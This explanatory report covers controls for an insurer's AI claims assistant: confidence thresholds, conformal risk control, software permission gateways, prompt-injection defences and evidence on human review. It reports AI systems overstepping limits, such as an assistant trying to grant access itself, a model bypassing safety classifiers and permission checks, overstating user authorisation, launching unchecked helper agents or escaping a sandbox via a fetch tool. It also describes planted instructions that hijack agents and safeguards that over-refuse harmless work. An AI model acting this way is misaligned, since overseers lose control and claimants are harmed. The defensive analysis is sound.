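*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace this idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules that weigh the harm of a wrong classification against the harm of declining to classify. The insurer's break-even rate leads to a similar rule for single cases, under which the insurer would skip the review of any summary that is more than 95% likely to be right. This rule works only if the assistant's confidence is well calibrated, which it often is not.

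Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested a way to set the threshold without trusting the model's own figure. Their models acted as judges, predicting which of two texts most people would prefer. The researchers took 500 cases with known human answers, began with a very strict threshold and lowered it step by step. At each step they counted how often the judge disagreed with people on the cases above the threshold, and calculated an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. They stopped at the last threshold where the bound was still within the target.

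Three models worked in sequence. A small, cheap model judged each case first. If its confidence was below the threshold, it passed the case to a larger one. If the largest model was not confident either, the system gave no answer. To measure confidence, the researchers prompted a model several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and checked how much its answers agreed. For GPT-4, this method had half the calibration error of simpler measures, such as asking the model how sure it was.

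In a test on pairs of summaries, the target was 90% agreement with people. The researchers repeated the test 1,000 times, splitting the data at random each time.

| Method | Cases answered | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 answers when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, with a threshold that just met the target on the 500 cases | 57.7% | 47.5% |
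| *Trust or Escalate* | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The researchers designed the method to meet the target in at least 90% of runs, and it did. Using the GPT-4 threshold with no safety margin produced answers for about as many cases but missed the target in more than half of runs. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin, because the full method also used two more models.

The guarantee holds only if the 500 cases come from the same source as the later ones. Jung and colleagues relaxed this condition by setting the thresholds on the output of some chat models and testing on the output of others, and the method still met its target in more than 90% of runs. New policy wording or a different mix of claims could be a bigger change for an insurer. Agreement of 90% would also meet only the standard for letters.

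A confidence threshold also doesn't reduce the evidence that a permission needs. The insurer would still need at least 59 clean cases above the threshold before it could stop checking those summaries. If 60% of summaries were above the threshold, that would take about 100 cases in all, and more if any of the 59 were wrong.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a more general method for setting a threshold, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). The user chooses a loss and a target α. For a loss between 0 and 1, the method picks the least strict setting at which

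(total loss on n test cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 amounts to adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong summary that nobody checks and 0 otherwise, meeting a 5% target takes 19 cases without a loss, compared with 59 for the upper bound.

The number is lower because the guarantee is weaker. The expected loss on the next case is within the target only on average over all the sets of test cases the insurer might have drawn. If the set it drew was a lucky one, the expected loss may exceed the target. *Trust or Escalate* gives a stated level of confidence in the particular threshold chosen, which is closer to what a manager needs when she signs a permission.

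*NL2RCtrl* (2026) states the assumptions. The test cases and the future case must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The loss must have an upper limit and must never rise as the rule gets stricter, and the strictest rule must meet the target. The insurer can always satisfy the last condition by sending every case to a handler. Exchangeability is harder to satisfy because it fails when a hospital changes its forms or the provider updates the model.

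The choice of loss can also mislead, because a loss that counts wrong, unchecked summaries as a share of all cases includes the cases that a handler checked. If 60% of summaries go unchecked, a 5% target for all cases would allow an error rate of 8.3% among the unchecked ones, well above break-even. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) and *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) deal directly with the error rate among accepted answers. The first connects it to conformal risk control through a linear loss.

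Other extensions loosen the original method or apply it more widely. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) uses permitted risk that the standard procedure leaves unused. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the guarantee to a system's actions, for problems where the loss has no threshold to adjust. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) includes a procedure that uses feedback to adjust the threshold after each case. That would help when claims change over time, but an unchecked summary provides no feedback unless someone later samples it to see whether it was right.

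All of these methods depend on a confidence score that separates good outputs from bad ones. If the score does this poorly, the insurer can meet its target only by sending nearly everything to a handler. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) finds that one common score, entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible answers, is inadequate on its own. The paper also tunes its thresholds on separate data without claiming a conformal guarantee. Omissions are the most worrying case for the insurer, because an assistant that has overlooked the specialist's letter may be just as confident as one that has read it.

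### What expected cost leaves out

An average loss doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. The $15,000 average for a wrongful denial could mean that nearly every one costs about that much, or that 999 in 1,000 cost about $5,000 and the last costs $10 million because a patient died. The formula gives the same result either way, and a test with 448 clean cases can't show which is true. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to CVaR, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The method still requires exchangeable cases, and the insurer would need data on very bad outcomes, which are rare. Capping the loss is usually more practical, for instance by limiting how many claims the assistant can process before someone inspects a sample.

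The average error rate also doesn't show who bears the errors. Suppose 0.5% of denial recommendations are wrong, which is below break-even, but the rate is 5% for the one claimant in twenty who writes in poor English and about 0.26% for everyone else. The overall rate would justify dropping review, even though those claimants face nearly twenty times the risk of the others. Measuring harm in dollars can make this worse. If the insurer used lost wages, a wrongful denial would count as a smaller loss when the patient was poor, and the formula would allow more errors against poor patients. The insurer should set a maximum error rate for each group as well as for the overall average, and use the same value of L for the same medical harm.

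Legal limits on the assistant's authority apply regardless of the calculation. For denials, even 30,000 clean cases could justify only letting the assistant make recommendations to a qualified reviewer. The break-even formula does not apply to that step, because the review stays in place. Instead, the insurer would have to compare reviewers' decisions with and without the assistant's advice, on claims where the insurer already knows the right answer.

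## Enforcing permissions in software

Recording a permission does not stop the assistant from exceeding it. If the hypothetical insurer allows summaries but not recommendations, software has to enforce that limit on every claim, regardless of what the model generates or a handler requests. The insurer can build limits into the tools the model uses and into the way its text reaches people. The model's developer will already have built in some limits of its own.

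### Why an instruction is not a limit

The easiest way to set a limit is to write it into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. The insurer could add the sentence "Never say whether to pay a claim", and the assistant would probably comply most of the time. But the model processes that sentence together with the handler's question and dozens of documents from strangers, and any of these can affect the answer. Nothing outside the model checks whether the answer follows the instruction.

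A model can exceed its authority even when no one is attacking it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself.

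Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes similar behaviour inside the company. Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. They show that permission checks have to run where the model cannot disable them.

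Instructions are still worth writing because they make problems rarer. On one coding test, Fable 5.1 sometimes made small changes to files outside its task at higher effort settings, and Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief helped reduce these changes. The insurer can expect its instruction about paying claims to have a similar effect, but needs another way to stop the advice that still appears.

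### Restrictions by the developer

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted.

Fable's cybersecurity safeguards work in two steps. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends anything that looks related to hacking to a separate model. That model uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead. The safeguards triggered consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with such tasks than Opus 4.8.

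OpenAI divides access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way: the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and a small group gets fuller access.

Restricting a model by capability lets a developer sell it for ordinary work while withholding its most dangerous skills from strangers. However, Anthropic says its safeguards are extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

The safeguards mainly hinder people whose harmless work resembles dangerous work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when the previous version was released in June, reported that under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards on average and acknowledged that some of those requests were harmless. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that went to the weaker model "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic claims that the newer version raises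 60% fewer false alarms about cybersecurity, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. The system card adds that the classifiers still block some harmless uses because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin.

Cyber safeguards may also impair unrelated work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. The gap is only about twice its standard error, so its true size is uncertain. In defence of the arrangement, thezvi argues that without the safeguards, the public would realistically have had Opus 4.8 for everything, not an unrestricted Mythos.

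These restrictions do little to enforce the invented insurer's own limits. They divide requests by subject and apply to all ordinary customers, and no developer can know that this insurer forbids advice on denials. They can also weaken the insurer's evidence. If a claim about an infectious disease triggered a biology safeguard, Opus 4.8 might write the summary, although the insurer had tested only Fable 5.1. The insurer should find out whether its software can detect such a switch, and either test both models or send those claims to a handler.

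### Rules at a gateway

The most dependable place to limit a model that acts through tools is a gateway, a program between the model and its tools. The model can issue a request to open a file or send a letter, but only the gateway can pass it to the tool.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes such a gateway, built from products AWS sells. The gateway uses rules written in Cedar, a language for access policies, and denies any action that no rule permits, which is the principle of fail-safe defaults from 1975. A rule that forbids an action overrides all rules that permit it, so a careless new permission cannot undo an existing prohibition.

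The gateway also leaves forbidden tools out of the list it shows the model, since a model is unlikely to call a tool it has never seen. It still checks each call, including the details of the request. The invented insurer could use those details to let the assistant open only documents that belong to the claim it is working on. In an emergency, staff can load a single rule that denies everything, typically within seconds. AWS raises and lowers access by a trust score, but an organisation can use the gateway without one. The article describes a design and gives no results from customers.

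Some of AWS's checks, such as a search for phrases that often appear in planted instructions, run inside the agent's own software. AWS treats these as a first filter and relies on the gateway to stop what they miss.

In *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed rules are not enough because an agent's reliability changes as it reads new material. They propose dividing trust in the agent by the risk of the action. Software would allow the action if the ratio was high, ask a person if it was in between, and refuse if it was low. This would require estimating both trust and risk, which is hard.

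They also prove that no program can tell in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. They imagine an agent that runs some other program and deletes vital files only if that program finishes. Predicting the deletion in every case would require predicting whether any given program finishes, which is known to be impossible. This is a good reason not to rely on inspecting an agent beforehand, but it is not an argument against a gateway, which can refuse every deletion without predicting whether the agent will attempt one.

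A gateway enforces only the rules it is given, and a tool may do more than its name suggests. Anthropic found in testing that a tool for fetching web pages could let a model run its own code through outside websites and so escape its restricted environment. The company then limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation.

### Credentials and approvals for one action

A gateway offers little protection if the assistant holds a powerful password. Vuppala warns against giving an agent a shared administrator account, because anyone who can influence the agent can use that account's powers. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. The log would also record only the account, not who wanted the change or who approved it.

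His alternative is to grant authority for one action. In his example, an employee called Emily asks an assistant to request permission for her to view a dashboard. The software shows her exactly what the assistant will submit, and she confirms it. The software then records the assistant, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. That authority works once and expires if unused. A different dashboard needs a new confirmation.

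Even then, the assistant cannot grant the access. Its credential, the digital key that identifies it to other software, works only for requests to check access. A separate service holds the key for making changes, and it reads the approved details from the stored record, not from anything the assistant writes. If Emily adds that the matter is urgent and the assistant tries to grant the access, the application rejects the request.

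Vuppala also points out that an approval proves nothing if the agent can press the approval button itself. For risky actions, he would require something the agent cannot produce, such as a fingerprint.

The invented insurer could use the same method for a letter that a handler has to approve. The software would store the exact text she saw and send only that text to the claimant named on her screen. If the assistant changed even one word, it would need her approval again. This would ensure that the insurer sends what she approved, but she might still approve a letter without reading it carefully.

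### Choosing tools from the task

Granting permissions task by task requires deciding which tools each task needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested whether software can make that decision from a description of the task.

The design starts from a common arrangement in which an agent gets every tool its department may use. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, then reads the task and predicts which of those tools the task requires. Finally, fixed rules remove risky combinations, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites, unless company policy allows them for that department.

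Noyan tested the design on a fictional company with six departments, 15 kinds of access and 600 task descriptions, using 500 of the descriptions to train the classifier and the other 100 to test it. Each kind of access was worth one to three points depending on its risk, so an agent with all 15 kinds had 31 points.

| What limits the agent's tools | Risk-weighted access removed | Tasks missing a tool they need |
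|---|---|---|
| Department limit alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus rules on combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

Limiting access by task removed three times as much access as limiting it by department. However, the measure also rewards removing tools the task needed, so an agent with no tools would score 100%. Nearly a quarter of the tasks would have stalled or gone back to a person. With only 100 test cases, the true share could be from about 16% to 32%.

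Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a setting would be fit for practical use if it left fewer than 10% of tasks without a tool they needed and reached a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is roughly the share of granted tools that tasks needed. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose commercial model, left only 11% of tasks without a needed tool but gave 42% of tasks at least one tool they did not need.

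The rules forbidding certain pairs of tools had no effect in the main test, because the classifier had never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules reduced access in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Almost all the blocked tasks needed only one tool from a forbidden pair. Noyan therefore recommends stopping an agent when it tries to use the second tool, but has not tested this.

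All the task descriptions were honest, but an attacker who could alter one might cause the classifier to grant too much authority. The invented insurer has few enough tasks that staff can list the tools for each by hand, which avoids both this danger and the stalled tasks. A classifier makes more sense where people give an agent hundreds of kinds of work.

The insurer can still learn from the classifier's mistakes. A quarter of the unnecessary grants were for reading databases, a single permission that covered both harmless and sensitive data. If the insurer requires separate permissions for contact details and medical records, the assistant can write an acknowledgement letter without access to anyone's diagnosis.

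### Limits on what adds up

An agent can do harm through a series of actions even if its rules allow each one. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) give the example of planted text that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly until nobody can use it. Their system, which they developed mainly at the AI company Perplexity, keeps a running count during each task.

RATION takes some limits from the user's request. If the user asks for an email to one person or a payment of at most $200, the software blocks any other recipient or larger sum. It takes other limits from past runs of similar tasks: a list of the tools those runs used, and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact outsiders, and the amount of text processed. Each threshold is set at the 95th percentile, which about one ordinary run in twenty exceeded.

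The thresholds are much softer than the other limits. When an agent is about to exceed one, the software holds the action and tells the agent to reread the request. The agent may then propose the same action again, and the threshold rises by half. A threshold of 20 calls would become 30 after one warning and 45 after two.

The researchers tested RATION on four sets of tasks in which attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read. Each cell gives the result without RATION, then with it.

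| Test set | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

One attack in six still succeeded on DTap, the hardest set. A competing defence that restricts the available tools reduced the attack success rate to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack.

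Most of the protection came from the simplest limits. On AgentDyn, limits taken from the user's request alone reduced successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%, and adding the list of tools reduced them to 5.9%. Adding the thresholds reduced them to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the telecommunications part of DTap, the thresholds stopped no further attacks. An insurer with no record of past runs could therefore get much of the benefit by limiting recipients and amounts. The thresholds may work less well in an office than in these tests, where the past runs came from the same sets of tasks.

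Attackers succeeded more often when they knew how RATION worked. In the telecommunications tasks, their success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. The two attacks that learned from repeated attempts succeeded only by altering tool descriptions, which RATION assumes nobody can change. When the researchers restored the original descriptions, the rate fell to 1.2%.

In one of these attacks, the agent received a false billing rule that required rounding amounts up. It looked up the right customer and retrieved the correct figure of $75.89, but told the user that the bill was $80.00. RATION did not intervene, because it checks how an agent uses tools, not whether its answers are true.

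### Limits on text

The invented insurer's most important limit has the same problem because no rule about files or tools can allow summaries while forbidding recommendations. The insurer therefore has to control the text itself. Noyan and Du and colleagues measured tool use, so their results don't include error rates for controls on text.

**Fixed templates** are the strictest option. For an acknowledgement, ordinary software can supply all the wording while the assistant identifies only the claim number and the recipient. The software can check both against the claims database before sending the letter. The assistant cannot promise coverage in such a letter because it writes none of the text. But a template cannot answer someone who writes that she has run out of medicine, so the assistant needs a way to escalate a message like that instead.

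A summary needs more freedom, but a template can still help. The software could require an exact quotation and a page number for each fact, and check that the words appear on that page. This would catch invented quotations. However, poor scans would cause false alarms, and the assistant could still leave out a decisive passage.

**Separate endpoints** let the software handle each task separately. A handler would press "Summarise" on a claim instead of typing into a general chat box, and the request would carry its own instructions, access and output format. The insurer would not build an endpoint for recommending denials. Handlers then couldn't ask the assistant whether to pay a claim, but its summaries could still include an opinion.

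**A classifier for advice** could read each summary and hold back any that contains an opinion on the claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 10,000 summaries contain advice, and that the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. It would stop 190 summaries with advice, miss 10 and hold back 392 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. To show that it misses fewer than 5%, by the standard used earlier for summaries, the insurer would need to test it on 59 summaries that contain advice, and it would have to catch them all. These should include subtle cases such as "the policy normally excludes this", because a classifier that catches only "deny this claim" would falsely reassure the insurer.

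Noyan notes that a small model can supervise a much stronger one in the narrow job of predicting tools, but that this does not extend to judging the stronger model's output. An advice classifier has to judge that output, which is harder.

**An interface without a verdict** could show the handler each condition of the policy beside the relevant passages and leave the conclusion to her. The designers would also have to remove anything that implies a verdict, such as a red mark, a score or a count of "conditions not met", since these can convey a decision almost as clearly as a sentence. The choice and order of passages can also steer her, and no software check will reliably detect that.

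| Control | What it stops | What can still get through | What the insurer should measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Unapproved wording | A wrong entry in a field | Share of letters with a wrong entry |
| Separate endpoints | Requests for tasks with no permission | Advice inside a permitted summary | Share of summaries that contain advice |
| Advice classifier | Advice it recognises | Subtle advice and misleading omissions | Misses and false alarms |
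| No verdict shown | A ready-made answer | A slanted choice of evidence | How often handlers reach the same wrong answer from the display alone |

The template is enough for letters. For summaries, the insurer would do best to combine all four, since each misses something that another can catch.

### One request from arrival to release

Suppose a handler at the fictional insurer wants a summary of a claim for an expensive drug. The file includes an invoice with a hidden instruction to email the whole file to an outside address.

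1. The handler presses "Summarise". The software, not the assistant, attaches her identity, the claim number and the name of the task.
2. The software looks for a current permission. It finds one that allows a draft summary, which a handler must check. If the permission had expired, the software would refuse and tell the person accountable for it.
3. The software issues a credential that can read this claim's documents for ten minutes and do nothing else.
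4. The assistant reads the invoice and, following the hidden instruction, tries to send an email. The gateway has no rule that permits this, so it refuses and records the attempt in a log that the assistant cannot edit. The software discards the assistant's work, because the invoice may have influenced the summary as well, and marks the invoice for a security check.
5. The assistant starts again without the invoice and fills in the template. The software confirms that every quotation matches its page and that every document has a line, including one for the invoice that reads "not summarised".
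6. The advice classifier flags the last sentence, which states that the policy appears to exclude the drug. The software withholds the summary and escalates the claim to the handler, with a list of the documents and a note that she must work from the file.

The software should not ask the assistant to rewrite the summary until a version passes, because that would favour advice the classifier misses. If the classifier breaks down, the software should withhold every summary until someone repairs it.

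If the classifier had found nothing, the handler would have received the summary as a draft, with the evidence beside each condition and no verdict. She would then have compared it with the file, including the invoice, and recorded her decision through her own account. The assistant's credential cannot be used to record decisions, so even a summary that wrongly contained advice could not deny the claim by itself.

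## How well human review catches errors

The hypothetical insurer usually limits its assistant's autonomy by having a person approve the work. This protects claimants only if the person notices mistakes. The insurer's cost estimates assumed that reviewers catch 60% of errors on every task, but measured rates range from under 15% to over 90%, depending on who checks the output, what they compare it with and how many items they have already approved.

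### Doctors checking AI drafts

The experiment closest to the insurer's situation is a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt the name of a drug, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, as a stomach bug.

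In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, each physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the one in the reply about a child. One physician corrected all four. Yet 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% said they trusted them.

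Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error. An insurer would therefore be misled if it treated edits as a sign of careful review.

If 1% of denial recommendations were wrong and reviewers caught a third of those errors, review would not appear worthwhile under the break-even formula. Each review would cost $60 and prevent only $50 of expected harm.

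The study was small, and its average depends on which four errors the researchers chose. Every physician worked from drafts, so the results don't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes writing the replies themselves. It is also unclear whether doctors would do better in a real clinic. They might take more care with real patients, but errors would probably be rarer than four in 18 drafts, and Biro and colleagues suspect that seeing mostly good drafts made the physicians less vigilant.

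### Why dictated notes look so much better

Human review seems to work well in research on dictated medical notes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes up consultations, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Those figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). They are the shares of notes with at least one significant error, and they combine the work of two groups of reviewers. The researchers followed 217 notes that doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it.

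| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced significant errors by 91%. The doctors then removed about half of the few remaining, though some doctors seem to have barely read their notes. Transcriptionists replace a word they cannot make out with a row of question marks, which the doctor is supposed to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found these marks in 16 signed notes, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

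The transcriptionists in the 2018 study had advantages over the physicians in Biro's study. Editing was their job, and they had a recording to check against. Many of the errors were also obvious nonsense, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial high resolution anoscopy", whereas a language model's mistakes usually read smoothly. The 2018 study is therefore weak evidence that a busy professional will catch errors in a fluent draft, but it suggests that a reviewer can do very well with a source and enough time to check the draft against it.

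At the hypothetical insurer, a handler who checks each line of a summary against the file is reviewing it as the transcriptionist would. If she only reads the summary before approving it, her review is more like that of the doctor signing a note. Even a handler who checks every line may miss omissions, which O'Kane and colleagues describe as particularly hard to spot.

### Deliberately wrong advice

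To measure how strongly recommendations sway the people who review them, researchers give professionals deliberately wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

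Physicians given the model's unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, including three where both groups had sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores in those three, the gap in the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group that worked without the model, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

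Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

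Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were 62.5% accurate when a decision-support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% accurate when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to feel more confident with the system on, but their confidence did not match the system's accuracy.

People can still do better with advice than without it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers that 46 physicians gave with and without a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with help. But when a physician's unaided answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer about 35% of the time.

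Citations made the physicians more willing to follow the model, whether or not it was right. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a citation and 34% when it didn't. They resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. The cited answers may have been more persuasive in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

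This matters for the insurer because its summaries show a quotation and page number beside each policy condition. The quotation makes a summary easier to check, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary. A reviewer has to open the file to see whether the next paragraph contradicts the quotation.

A cardiology trial gives more favourable evidence. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of a model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified the hallucinations, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. They often described the hallucinations as mild, and one example was a feature that was not in the scan report. A specialist can check a detail like that against the record more easily than she can catch a plausible but wrong diagnosis, which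 requires reasoning through the case again.

Wrong advice from a person can be just as harmful as wrong advice from an AI. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate whether they thought it came from an AI or a radiologist. The reviewer could still be misled if a junior colleague replaced the insurer's AI assistant, although one colleague would probably not repeat the same mistake across thousands of claims.

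### How an accurate draft can steer its reader

An accurate draft can influence a decision through what it leaves out, and also through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer or figure one sees. If a summary opens with "the claimant requests $40,000 for an experimental treatment", the handler may start looking for reasons to refuse. She might read the same file differently if the summary opened with the two standard treatments that had failed, though neither version contains a mistake for her to correct.

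Experiments on writing show a similar effect on opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without suggestions, while others used an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant's opinion affected what people wrote, as judged by a separate group of 500 people, and also shifted the views the writers expressed in a survey afterwards.

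Longer AI suggestions may influence people more. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier work in which whole-paragraph suggestions influenced users' opinions more than shorter ones. It also describes experiments in which people wrote more positive reviews with a positively skewed model and more negative ones with a negatively skewed model.

Later research examines how this happens and whom it affects. *Reactive Writers* (2026) uses another assistant with a fixed opinion about social media to study how suggestions change the way people develop ideas as they write. It notes that even an assistant with no intended opinion has to choose which arguments and examples to offer. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies readers, who may form a distorted view of the writer and her opinions.

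The effect could be smaller for claims handlers than for people writing about social media, because a policy's wording limits what handlers can decide. These experiments didn't measure the effect on handlers. Still, an easy precaution is for the insurer to have the handler record her decision before she asks the assistant to draft a letter explaining it. Otherwise, a well-written denial letter might help persuade her that the denial is right.

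A handler can also influence the model's answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's first guess may steer the model towards a wrong answer, which then seems to confirm the guess. Similarly, a handler who asked only for reasons to deny a claim could mistake the model's answer for independent support for denial.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. The best figures on this come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

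Users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to an earlier Anthropic figure quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so users could read every prompt and still approve nearly all of them. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They may pay more attention to a plan because it involves a real choice about their work, or they may disagree with plans more often.

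Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands, using 1,053 testers hired through a research company. The research company replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They stopped the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

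Those testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers protecting their employer's systems might do better. The fall during a session may also partly reflect differences between people, since those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to support a switch from manual approval to an automated check. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is low enough that an organisation should not assume its own approvals work.

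Frequent prompts also encourage people to skip review altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had turned off permission prompts at some point or told the agent not to ask again about a class of commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. The invented insurer's handlers may not be able to turn off approval, but they can approve summaries without opening the file, which has much the same effect.

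### What checking costs

Careful review takes time, and AI drafts save less time than one might expect. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) is a study of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, where software drafted replies to patients' messages. The median response took 331 seconds when staff started from a draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. That is a saving of about 7%.

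Staff started from only 19.4% of the drafts they saw. Saving 24 seconds on each draft used comes to less than eight minutes per 100 drafts seen. Spending six seconds glancing at each of the other 81 would cancel that saving. The time lost may be greater. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone. The system also wrote drafts for messages that never received a reply, which were 80% of the total.

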